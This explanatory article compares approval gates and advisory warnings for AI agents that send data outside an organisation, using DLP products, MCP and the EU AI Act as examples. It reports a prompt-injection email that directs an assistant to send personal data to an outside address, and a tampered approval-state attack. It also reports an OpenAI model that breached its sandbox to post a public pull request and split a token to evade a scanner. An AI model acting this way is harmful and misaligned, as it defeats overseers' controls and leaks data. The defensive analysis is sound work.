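# Approval gates and advisory warnings for AI agent actions that send data outside an organisation

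## Outbound actions and the ways to check them

Approval gates and advisory warnings are two ways for an organisation to control what its AI agents send to outsiders. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and carry out the steps itself, by reading files and web pages, running commands and operating other programs. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, similarly defines agents as systems that plan and take autonomous actions with effects on the real world. Many of those actions stay inside the organisation. An outbound action makes data available to someone outside it, whether or not that was its purpose. An approval gate holds the action until a person approves it, while an advisory warning points out a risk without stopping the action. Organisations can also record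 the action silently, forbid it, or choose something in between.

### How data leaves

An agent with ordinary office access can send data out in at least six ways:

- Email. The agent writes the text, attaches files and picks the recipients. Calendar invitations belong here as well, because according to Google's *About DLP for Gmail* an event with guests makes Gmail send them a message with the details.
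- Upload. The agent copies a file to a storage service or website that the organisation does not control.
- Form. The agent types data into the fields of someone else's web page and submits it.
- Code push. Programmers keep code in repositories, many of them on the hosting site GitHub, and anyone can read a public one. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, counts the surrounding text as outbound content too: commit messages, comments, and the descriptions of pull requests (proposals to change a repository). A push can also send data later, when a script inside it runs, reads a store of passwords and posts them elsewhere.
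- Changed sharing permission. The file stays where it is, and the agent opens it to an outsider or to anyone who has the link.
- Web request. The agent asks a server for a page or an image, and the address of that page or image contains data.

The web request is the least obvious channel. Suppose an agent loads this made-up address:

`https://images.example/logo.png?note=acme-renewal-price-480000`

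When the agent loads this picture, the server logs the request, and whoever runs the server can read in it the price at which Acme is about to renew its contract. OpenAI, in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), points out that the user may never notice, since an agent can make such a request in the background while it previews a link or loads an embedded image. OpenAI's remedy is to check the address automatically against an index of public pages. The agent can also write a link that contains the data, which is then sent when somebody opens the link.

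Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, describes how it works with agents. The attacker gets sensitive information into the inputs of a tool the agent is allowed to use, and the tool delivers it to an inbox, document or server the attacker controls. MITRE's examples include updates to customer records and generated images and videos, so the six channels are the common ones but not a complete set.

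### Why harmful sends happen

Sometimes the user names the wrong file or recipient, and the agent does exactly as asked. Organisations had this problem long before agents, and many run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing content and warns about it, blocks it or logs it.

In other cases the user's instructions are sound and the agent misjudges what to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a clear example. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI model designed to work alone for long periods attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post results as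 a pull request on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and then opened the pull request on the public repository.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record submissions cite the pull request, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which had read it during an evaluation by another company. Deleting a sent message or closing a public post does not remove copies, so a check on outbound actions can prevent the harm only if it works before the data leaves.

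Nobody attacked the model in that case. The benchmark's instructions were written for ordinary participants, with no intention of obtaining OpenAI's data. In a prompt injection, by contrast, somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads, in order to make it act against its user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a colleague's follow-up about restructuring materials. Further down, it claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system" at an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the agent,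 and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, as any outbound channel can.

NIST makes the same distinction between risks from adversarial data and risks from models that do harm without it. It adds another category, insecure models, such as those corrupted by poisoned training data. The effects of such corruption would probably look like misjudgement to a person reviewing the agent's actions.

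The cause of an error affects how well a check can catch it. A user who picked the wrong recipient will see that same recipient in the approval request and may well approve it. If the agent misjudged the task or was redirected by an attacker, the request shows the user something he never asked for, so he is more likely to notice.

### Six responses to one email

An account manager asks an agent to arrange deliveries with a supplier. The agent drafts an email and attaches the full customer spreadsheet, with names, phone numbers and order values, although the supplier needs only the addresses. The organisation can respond in six ways, listed below from weakest to strongest.

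| Response | What happens to the email | If nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The software records the send for later review. | The spreadsheet reaches the supplier. |
| Label | The software marks the email, for instance as confidential. | The spreadsheet reaches the supplier with the mark on it. |
| Advisory warning | The account manager sees a notice about customer data while the agent carries on. | The spreadsheet reaches the supplier. |
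| Block with override | The software stops the email. The account manager can lift the block, usually by giving a reason that the software logs. | The spreadsheet stays inside. |
| Approval gate | The agent stops and shows the email to a person, who approves or refuses it. | The spreadsheet stays inside. |
| Hard deny | The software stops the email, and nobody can lift the block from within the agent's session. | The spreadsheet stays inside. |

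Current products offer all of these. Gmail's rules for outgoing mail can log, label or block a message, or quarantine it until an administrator reads it and releases or refuses it. If labelling is the only outcome, Google sends the message without a confirmation dialog. Microsoft's DLP software offers blocks with override, where an employee picks a business justification from a list or types one in. Anthropic supports hard denies by letting an organisation write deny rules for Claude Code that apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

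The ranking of these checks by strength is clear at the ends but less certain in the middle. A block with override starts with a refusal that the user may reverse, whereas a gate holds the action until someone approves or rejects it. If an administrator makes that decision, the gate is the stronger check, because the account manager cannot approve his own email. If the account manager can approve it himself with a single click, the gate may require less effort than an override that needs a written reason. Hard denies also vary in strength depending on how they are built. OpenAI intended its sandbox to prevent any contact with GitHub, but the restriction lasted only an hour.

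An automatic reviewer is a model or rule that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model examines most shell commands and network requests before they run. Both human and automatic reviewers can be measured by their catch rate, which is the share of dangerous requests they refuse, and by their false alarms, which are warnings or blocks set off by legitimate actions. People can also develop approval fatigue, which means they scrutinise requests less as they answer many of them, most of them harmless.

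### What happens when nobody answers

If nobody responds, an approval gate blocks the action, while an advisory warning lets it go ahead. Vendors use the word "warning" loosely, so this difference is a better way to tell the two apart than the name on the dialog.

Some dialogs are worded as warnings but hold the action until the user responds. Microsoft's *Data loss prevention policy tip reference for new Outlook for Windows* includes a sample whose title begins with "WARNING". According to the text beneath, the email "cannot be sent" until the user corrects the problem or provides a justification. If the user does nothing, the email isn't sent, so by the test of silence this is a block with override. OpenAI's dialog for unverified links, titled "Check this link is safe", also waits for the user to open the link, which makes it an approval gate. Even the Gmail rule that Google calls "Warn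 users" holds a message in the web version until the sender clicks "Send anyway". This is the mildest kind of block with override, because Gmail logs the choice but doesn't ask for a reason. A vendor's figures on how many people heed its warnings may therefore include, or consist entirely of, responses to blocks.

Microsoft lets administrators hold an Outlook message while the DLP check runs. If the check takes longer than the limit they have set, a "Send anyway" button appears, but the message stays on hold unless someone presses it. Administrators can set the limit high enough that the button never appears.

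The other hard case is an unattended run, such as an overnight or scheduled job. An advisory warning then amounts to a log entry, because the agent sends the spreadsheet and the account manager only reads the warning in the morning. A dialog that waits for a click doesn't work either, since no one is there to respond, so the software needs some other rule.

Google's "Warn users" setting shows how much can depend on that rule. In web Gmail, the sender sees the warning dialog. If the message comes from a third-party email program over SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail, Gmail blocks it instead. If another Google service created the message automatically, as Calendar does with invitations, Gmail sends it and logs the event. Google wrote these rules for employees' mail and does not discuss agents. But Gmail would presumably block an agent that sent the customer data through an SMTP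 program, with no way for the agent to override the block, and would presumably send and log a calendar invitation containing the same data.

Products handle approval requests in at least two ways when no one is there to answer them. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an action that sends a message may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it. When Claude Code runs without an interactive session, it denies by default any call that needs approval, unless the organisation has approved the call in advance or supplied another way to answer the request. Pausing keeps the action available for later but stalls the task, while denial lets the agent continue without that step. Both are approval gates because the action does not go ahead without approval.

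The test applies to automatic reviewers too, because they can also fail to answer. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, lets an organisation connect an outside security service that examines each proposed action. If the service returns no decision within one second, Microsoft writes, the agent "assumes approval and continues". Administrators can choose to block the action when the service is late or returns an error, but the default is to allow it. Anthropic chose the opposite default for the server-side review in Claude Code's auto mode, where an action without a verdict does not run. Even if the two reviewers had identical catch rates, they could protect the spreadsheet very differently when the network is slow.

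### Who receives the warning

A warning to the user reaches the person who knows what the task was for. For example, an account manager can quickly tell that a supplier doesn't need order values. But the warning only helps if the user is there and reads it in time.

An administrator knows the organisation's rules and can see patterns across many agents, but seldom knows why a particular supplier needed a file, and often receives the alert after the event. The systems that alert administrators are also separate from those that block actions. If an organisation using Microsoft's Defender security product has not connected a certain component, Microsoft still blocks suspicious agent activity, but the related alerts do not appear in the administrator's portal. The reverse is also common, where a log-only rule gives the administrator a full record of sends but does not block them.

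Warnings can also go to the agent itself. Claude Code can delegate part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that reports back to the first. An automatic reviewer examines the subagent's work, and if it finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top. This warning is strictly advisory, and only a language model reads it. It needs no human attention and works at any hour, but it relies on a model's judgement, which is a weak safeguard when poor judgement or an injected instruction caused the problem. Such feedback can even help an agent get around a check to finish its task. In another incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a scanner blocked the long-running model after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two fragments and reassembled them at runtime so that the scanner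 would not recognise it.

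## The case for requiring approval

Supporters of approval gates can argue in four steps:

1. Once data has reached an outsider, nobody can call it back.
2. The person who gave the agent its task often knows things that the software does not, such as who the recipient is.
3. Somebody has to answer for the decision to send.
4. The action should therefore wait for that person.

The argument applies well to an email to a stranger but less well to other outbound actions, and its premises are not enough to establish its conclusion.

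### Testing the premises

A disclosure cannot be undone once an email has been delivered or a post has been copied, but some channels leave time between the agent's action and the disclosure. A mail system can hold a message in a queue for ten minutes, during which the account manager can cancel it. A sharing link discloses nothing until someone opens it. If the storage service logs every access and the log is empty, revoking the link completely undoes the mistake.

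Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization*, uses the term "commit point" for the moment when an agent moves from reversible work to a side effect, such as a sent message, and argues that approval should come before it. A queue delays the commit point until it releases the message. That gives the account manager time to act on an advisory warning, but if he is in a meeting for those ten minutes, the spreadsheet still reaches the supplier.

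An organisation that can't recall leaked data can sometimes make it worthless. If a password leaks, an administrator can change it so that the leaked copy no longer works, though this is too late if someone has already used it. The organisation has no such remedy for a customer's phone number or the price of a contract renewal.

Software designers also support the premise about the person's knowledge. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents call tools that other programs provide. Its guide for programmers, *Multi-round-trip requests*, explains that a tool may need "something only the user has", such as a choice or a confirmation. The account manager knows what the supplier needs, but he probably doesn't know what the fortieth column of the spreadsheet contains, or whether a string of characters in a web address encodes a price. The agent has read files and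 planned a sequence of steps, and Crosley points out that the approval prompt often shows only the last step.

The person could record some of their knowledge in advance. If the organisation keeps a list of its suppliers' addresses, for example, software can check the recipient without asking anyone. The premise is therefore strongest where the right answer depends on facts that nobody has recorded.

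Accountability is a reason to name a responsible person, but that person can be named before the agent sends anything. A manager who authorises a weekly report to the auditors is responsible for every copy the agent sends under that authorisation. Approval at the time of sending adds a person's decision about the specific message, which is useful only if that person can see what they are approving and is free to refuse.

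Even if all three premises hold, a final action may still be harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that one outbound email in 1,000 would cause a loss of $50,000, and that approvers catch half of these. A gate then saves an average of $25 per email, well above the cost of a minute of an approver's time. If the loss were $500, the gate would save only 25 cents per email, less than that minute costs. The saving depends equally on the catch rate, so a gate saves nothing if approvers click through everything.

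### How a gate works in software

Suppose the account manager's agent tries to call `send_email` with a recipient, a message and the customer spreadsheet. The gate has to intercept the call, save the state of the run, show the call to a person, record their decision, link it to that exact call, resume or cancel, and discard stale approvals.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, intercepts tool calls that need approval. The developer marks a tool as always needing approval or writes a function that decides from the call's arguments whether approval is needed. Such a function could require approval only when the recipient is outside the company. The SDK checks whether approval is needed just before the tool would run. If it is and nobody has decided yet, the SDK adds the call to a list of pending approvals instead of executing it.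 The same happens when a second agent, working for the first, makes the call.

Developers can also base the rule on tool labels provided through MCP. The server, the program that provides the tool, can label it as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside entities. The client, the program that runs the agent, can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. If a tool has no labels, the client should assume that it can change data, is destructive and reaches outside entities. But Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and advises developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox. Interception also works only on the channels that the developer has covered, so an agent with an open command line can send the spreadsheet without calling `send_email`.

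Next, the software saves the run, because the account manager may take hours to answer. OpenAI's SDK returns the pending calls with the run's state, which the developer can store in a database and load later. The saved state includes the application's own data, so OpenAI advises developers to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the cloud computing company Cloudflare, describes approval waits that can last for months without keeping the agent running. When the agent acts by writing code, Cloudflare's software records the pending call and its arguments and stops the code. After approval, it reruns the code from the beginning, using logged results for completed calls so that the agent doesn't repeat them, and then executes the approved call.

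The approver then has to see what he is approving. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, to prevent malicious or accidental exfiltration. OpenAI's example prints the agent's name, the tool and the full arguments. However, the display and the action are separate pieces of code, so what the approver sees can differ from what the agent does. In Cloudflare's sample for expense claims, the approver's screen shows an amount of zero until the developer replaces the placeholder with the real figure.

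An approval record's value as evidence depends on what it stores. Cloudflare's sample log stores the workflow's identifier, the decision, the decider, the time and an optional reason. It doesn't store the arguments, so an investigator would have to find the recipient and the attachment elsewhere. The sample's approve button also sends the name "admin" no matter who clicks it. Crosley proposes a fuller record that includes the arguments, the rule that triggered the request, the evidence behind it, the expiry condition and the result.

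The hardest step is to tie the approval to the call. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a server that needs an answer from the user ends the call early and returns a question with a block of saved state. The client asks the user, then repeats the call with the answer and the same block, so the block passes through a program the server doesn't control. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a server that requests permission to delete files a, b and c. A compromised client returns an altered block that marks the confirmation step as complete and names a system password file instead. The server then deletes that file as though the user had approved it.

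Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to seal such a block cryptographically so that they can detect and reject any change. It recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest of the request's important parameters in the sealed block. A digest is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the new request's digest no longer matches the sealed one, and the server refuses the call.

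The seal doesn't stop someone from using the same approval twice, so a server that must send an email only once has to keep its own record of used approvals. The seal's protection also depends on which parameters the developer treats as important. If the digest covers the spreadsheet's name but not its contents, the agent can add columns between the approval and the send.

A standing approval deliberately covers more than one call. According to OpenAI, an approval in its SDK normally covers one call, but the developer can extend it to every later call of the same tool in the run. This saves many clicks at little risk when the tool reads files in a project folder. With `send_email`, however, approving one message to a supplier also approves later messages to anyone else. Crosley suggests a standing approval for drafts only, with a separate approval for each recipient before sending.

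After the account manager decides, the software resumes the run from its saved state. If the manager refuses, OpenAI's SDK passes the refusal to the model, and the developer can add a reason. A reason such as "Remove everything except the addresses" lets the agent prepare a better email, which also needs approval.

The gate needs an expiry rule for unanswered requests and unused approvals. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after four hours, escalate to a manager after 24, and set a limit of seven days. Its timeout example treats a missing approval as a timeout and stops with an error. Its basic example sets the same limit but lacks that check, and goes on to process the expense. If the wait ends as the timeout example implies, a gate copied from the basic example would let the action proceed after seven days without an answer. Software changes create a similar problem, since a task approved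 last week may resume in a program that now behaves differently. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state and resuming with the matching version.

### What rules ask for

The MCP specification says that a person should always be able to deny an agent's tool calls. But it uses "should" for recommendations and lets developers design the interaction as they like, so a client that sends email without asking can still comply.

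For authorised cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to deny data exfiltration outright and to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for explicit approval. If the review times out or becomes unavailable, the action should not run.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The uses listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Emailing customer data doesn't make an agent that arranges deliveries high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants could well be.

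The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article sets no limit on how often overseers may wrongly agree with the system.

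Article 14 doesn't require approval before each action for most high-risk systems. A deployer could satisfy it with monitoring and a stop button, if these suit the risks. But the power to "reverse" an output has little value once data has been delivered outside the organisation, so a provider who takes the article seriously has a reason to place the check before the send. The article prescribes a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera feed. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The article makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

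None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

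### Delay, unattended runs and blame

The most common complaint about approval gates is that they slow agents down. MCP's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Supporters of gates can reply that a well-designed gate holds up one call, not the whole job. In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can resolve some pending calls and let them proceed while others wait. The agent can also read, calculate and draft without asking, and stop for approval only before sending data outside the organisation.

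That reply doesn't cover time-sensitive messages. If the agent must submit a bid by noon and the approver is unavailable, the organisation loses the contract, which is also irreversible. Irreversibility is therefore an argument against a gate whenever a late message does as much damage as a wrong one.

Approval gates can also stall unattended runs. An agent that starts at midnight and reaches its first email at 12:05 may wait until morning with the rest of the job undone. Saved state, reminders and escalation make the wait manageable, and an organisation can arrange the job so that all sends come at the end. The account manager then finds finished work and a list of messages to approve. But at nine he may approve a message that was appropriate at midnight and no longer is, which is a good reason for short expiry times. Where the software cannot ask anyone, Körbächer recommends that it refuse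 cleanly rather than hang or fall back to something unsafe.

The objection about blame is more serious, because it uses the accountability premise to argue against the gate. Suppose the account manager clicks "approve" on his thirtieth request of the day and the customer data leaks. The log shows his name, but not that his employer chose an agent that asks too often or that the developer's screen hid the attachment. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a speaker named Walter warns that many people regard human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

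Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gives an untrained employee a stream of approvals for such a system would therefore breach its own duty. However, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an asymmetric split of responsibility between the providers and users of these systems for dealing with automation bias. An organisation can divide responsibility more fairly internally by recording what the approver saw, how many requests they had that day and what they decided, because an approval alone shows little more than that someone clicked a button.

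### Approval by the user or by a second person

So far the account manager has approved his own agent's email. An organisation can instead ask a colleague, a manager or an administrator to approve it, or require approval from both that person and the account manager. Which option is better depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the harmful send | The requesting user as approver | A second person as approver |
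|---|---|---|
| The user chose the wrong recipient | Sees the choice he has already made and may repeat it | Looks at it afresh, but may not know the right recipient |
| The agent misjudged the task | Can compare the email with what he asked for | Has to work out the task from the request |
| A prompt injection redirected the agent | May notice a recipient he never mentioned | May notice an unknown recipient, but can't be sure that the user didn't choose it |
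| The user wants to take data out | Approves it | Provides an independent check |

The last row shows most clearly why a second person should approve some actions. A user's approval offers no protection against that user. An employee who is leaving for a competitor can ask an agent to send him the customer list, then approve the email himself. In the two middle rows, the requesting user is the better approver, because the second person lacks the knowledge that justified asking a human. An organisation can narrow that gap by sending the second approver the original instruction along with the email.

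Two approvers help most when they judge separately. If each would catch 60 per cent of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, a gate that needs both approvals would catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If the second approver just trusts the first, the figure stays at 60 per cent. Article 14 requires separate verification for biometric identification, and showing the second approver "already approved by your colleague" discourages this. Requiring both approvals increases false alarms in the same way, since either person can refuse a legitimate email.

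The software also has to verify that there are two people. Cloudflare's sample for several approvers counts approvals and rejects a second one from the same user. But it accepts whatever user identity the calling program supplies, and it doesn't stop the person who requested the action from approving it. A developer who needs an independent approver has to verify the approver's identity, exclude the requester, and make sure the agent can't approve anything through the account manager's logged-in session.

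Adding a second approver takes more of the organisation's time, and the email can't be sent until both approvers have answered. The second approver also has to see the content to judge it, so the full customer spreadsheet goes to a colleague who may have no right to read it. For personnel or medical files, the organisation would need an approver who already has access to them, and in a small team the only person with access may be the user who made the request.

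## The case for warning without stopping

A second approver makes a gate stronger but slower, and most of the waiting achieves nothing because most of what an agent sends is legitimate. Advocates of advisory warnings argue that the delays from holding every outbound action do more harm than the gate prevents, and that employees who keep running into blocks move to channels nobody monitors. A warning tells the user what may be wrong, lets the work continue and leaves a record. OpenAI takes a similar approach to its own coding agents, aiming to "let developers move quickly on low-risk actions" and to make higher-risk ones explicit.

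Whether a gate is worth the delay depends on which actions it would hold and how much harm it could prevent. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails a month, one of them harmful. Holding all 1,000 would be wasteful, but a rule can pick out the 20 that contain customer data, and the organisation can apply either a gate or a warning to those. If 19 of the 20 are legitimate and each waits two hours for an approver, the gate causes 38 hours of needless delay a month and prevents at most one harmful email. That delay is worth accepting if the harmful email would contain the full customer list, but not if it would reveal only one phone number.

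The claim about unmonitored channels is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* advises against blocking people "unnecessarily" but gives no figures on what they do after a block. Coeur's *User How-To*, a company help page, explains how staff can override false alarms. If Outlook doesn't show the override option, it tells them to resend the email from the web version, which keeps it in the company's mail system. Agents also look for ways around blocks. Bedrock Data, which sells DLP for agents, warns in Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) that agents may change security settings to get past a block, and OpenAI's long-running model split a token to get past a scanner. This is only weak support for warnings, because an agent willing to evade a block can simply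 ignore a warning.

### How Microsoft's warnings work

Microsoft Purview, a data protection suite, includes the data loss prevention (DLP) software that many offices already use for employees' mail and files. An administrator writes a policy made up of rules. Each rule has conditions, such as the type of data, the label on a file or the recipient's domain, and actions to take when content meets them. The user then sees a policy tip, a short notice that Outlook displays above the recipients while they are still writing. The administrator can write the tip's text in up to 256 characters.

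Microsoft gives an example with three rules for files that contain personal data:

- If someone shares a file with fewer than five items of personal data inside the organisation, the software shows a tip and does nothing else.
- If the file has more than five items and stays inside, the software blocks access, but the user can lift the block by giving a business justification.
- If the file has more than five items and goes to outsiders, the software blocks access and allows no override.

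Taken literally, these rules don't cover a file with four items sent to an outsider, so the software would not even show a tip. A warning, like a block, appears only if somebody has written a matching rule.

When content matches several rules, the user sees only the tip from the most restrictive one, so they don't get several notices. If that rule allows an override, overriding it also overrides all the other rules the content matched.

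The software logs each justification, and administrators can use reports of false alarms to improve their rules. Advocates of warnings have this record in mind, but most of it comes from blocks, because Microsoft offers the override and its justification only where the rule also blocks. If an administrator asks for a justification on a rule that only notifies, the user sees the tip but has nowhere to type a reason. The log of a pure warning can therefore show that a rule matched, but not why the user went ahead. Users of the desktop versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint can also turn off tips that only notify, though not tips about blocks.

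### The pop-up before sending

A tip is easy to overlook, so Microsoft also offers a dialog that appears when the user clicks "Send" in Outlook. The *Oversharing Popups Playbook* describes three versions. The first warns users to check what they are sending, the second requires a justification or an acknowledgement, and the third blocks the email. Administrators choose between them by deciding whether the rule includes a blocking action and whether users can override it. They can also have the dialog list the recipients, the label and the attachments that triggered it. An account manager could then see that the customer spreadsheet was the problem, which a general notice about personal data wouldn't show.

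The timing of a warning matters as much as the type of dialog. Outlook's option to hold a message while the DLP check runs is off by default. Microsoft explains that when it is off, Outlook sends the email as soon as the user clicks, and the DLP service evaluates it afterwards and applies the rule's action. A blocking rule can still stop the email, but a warning comes too late. With the option on, administrators can make the user wait up to 9,999 seconds, nearly three hours, before the "Send anyway" button appears.

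The default also affects whether users must justify overriding a warning. According to a reply in *Purview DLP Behaviours in Outlook Desktop*, a discussion on Microsoft's community forum, users can click "Send anyway" without choosing a reason unless the administrator has configured the hold. This is weaker evidence than documentation, but an administrator can easily test the claim.

The table sorts these settings by what happens when the user doesn't respond to the notice. It assumes that the hold is on.

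| Purview setting | What the user sees | If the user doesn't respond | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | Nothing | The email goes out | Log |
| Notify | A policy tip | The email goes out | Advisory warning |
| Notify, justification required | A policy tip with no field for a reason | The email goes out | Advisory warning |
| Warning pop-up | A dialog after clicking "Send" | The email waits for a click | Mild block with override |
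| Block, override allowed | A tip or dialog that can ask for a reason | The email stays inside | Block with override |
| Block, no override | A refusal | The email stays inside | Hard deny |

Only the two "notify" rows are strictly warnings. Blocking in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, is an exception because it happens after the message is sent. When a message with sensitive data goes to an outsider, Microsoft blocks it within seconds and replaces it with a notice on both screens. Even if the sender can't override the block, a recipient who had the chat open may already have read the message.

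### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI attaches warnings to features, rather than to a particular email or file as Purview does. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. Lockdown Mode disables risky features instead of labelling them. In Codex, the label appears on the settings screen where a developer gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate. OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

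OpenAI makes roughly the general case for warnings, which is that the industry hasn't solved prompt injection, but some users are comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves. This works for people who risk only their own data. But if a developer at a company turns on internet access, the customers whose records the agent can read have had no say. The label also matters commercially, because *Elevated Risk labels* states that labelled features fall outside OpenAI's standard warranties.

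The label doesn't block any action. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* shows what can happen once a developer has turned the feature on. The developer asks Codex to fix a bug described on GitHub. The description includes a script that sends the latest commit message to an outside server, along with a request to run it. Codex runs the script and leaks the message. The developer may have seen the label weeks earlier, and the example includes no further warning at the moment of the leak.

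The protection comes from the settings that accompany the label, not from the label itself. Codex has no internet access by default, and a developer who enables it can limit it to chosen domains or to requests that only retrieve pages. The second limit would stop the script in OpenAI's example, because that script posts data to a server. But an agent can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it retrieves, as in the example of Acme's renewal price.

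OpenAI also combines the label with a gate. ChatGPT's developer mode, which lets the agent use any MCP tool, carries the label, and actions that change or send data require confirmation by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. If the user tells ChatGPT to remember an approval for a tool, it stops asking for confirmation for that tool for the rest of the conversation, but the label remains. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* puts the same label beside a Codex option that removes both the sandbox and all approval requests, which leaves the developer with only the warning.

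### Evidence that warnings change behaviour

The strongest evidence for warnings comes from a trial at a large academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system had caught opening patient records without permission between January and July 2018. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that the system had identified the access, that there was no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

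By the end of July, 4 (2 per cent) of the employees who received the warning email had again opened a record without permission. In the other group, 90 (40 per cent) had done so, committing 326 further violations in total. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the warning 95 per cent effective against repeat offences.

The difference is large, but the report of the trial has flaws. The trial is "nonrandomized" in the title, but the text describes the employees who got the warning as "randomly selected", without explaining how. The statistics paragraph includes an unrelated sentence about Medicaid costs at non-profit and for-profit hospitals. There is also a conflict of interest. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the company Protenus as lead sponsor, and Protenus' *On-the-Spot Intervention 95%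 Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022) identifies Culbertson as its chief executive.

Even a flawless trial of this kind would be weak evidence about agents. The employees had chosen to open the records, and 313 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group involved the same patient as the first. An email telling employees they had been seen may well end that sort of curiosity, but it wouldn't prevent an honest mistake about an attachment. Every warning in the trial was also correct, because the centre later verified each access as a breach. DLP warnings include false alarms, and people who receive many of those have a reason to stop reading the warnings. The employees also remembered the email, whereas an agent may start its next job with no memory of the last warning, so somebody has to add the lesson to its instructions or rules.

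Evidence from Cyberhaven, which sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, is closer to the case of sending data outside an organisation. Galbraith (2024), a marketing director at the company, reports in *Improve security with instant feedback* that risky behaviour fell by 73 per cent after companies introduced warnings and by 88 per cent after they introduced blocks. Cyberhaven analysed anonymous data on 3 million workers, from 20 days before each policy to 60 days after it. Behaviour didn't change at companies that only monitored their staff, which served as a rough control group.

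The companies chose their own policies, so those that chose blocks may have differed in other ways from those that chose warnings. Cyberhaven also counts only what its software detects. If some employees responded to blocks by sending files from their own phones, that would look like an improvement, so the figures can't settle the argument about unmonitored channels. The gap between the 73 and 88 per cent reductions may also understate the difference in leaks. For every 100 risky actions before the policy, 27 remain under warnings and users can complete any of them, while 12 remain under blocks and the software stops them. Some of the blocked actions may have been legitimate, though, such as sending a financial file to auditors, which is Galbraith's example of what strict blocking gets wrong.

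### Late warnings and unattended runs

The main objection to advisory warnings is that they come too late for a send that cannot be undone, and that nobody reads them during an unattended run. The hospital trial shows how much the lateness matters. Employees in the unwarned group averaged 2.45 violations, including the first, and those in the warned group averaged 1.02. The warning prevented nearly all the repeat violations but reduced the total by only 58 per cent, because it came after the first.

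Advocates can reply that many harmful sends are repeated. If an agent attaches the full customer spreadsheet to a weekly delivery email, a warning that the account manager reads after the first email can keep the spreadsheet out of the other 51 that year. This argument does not apply when a single email discloses everything.

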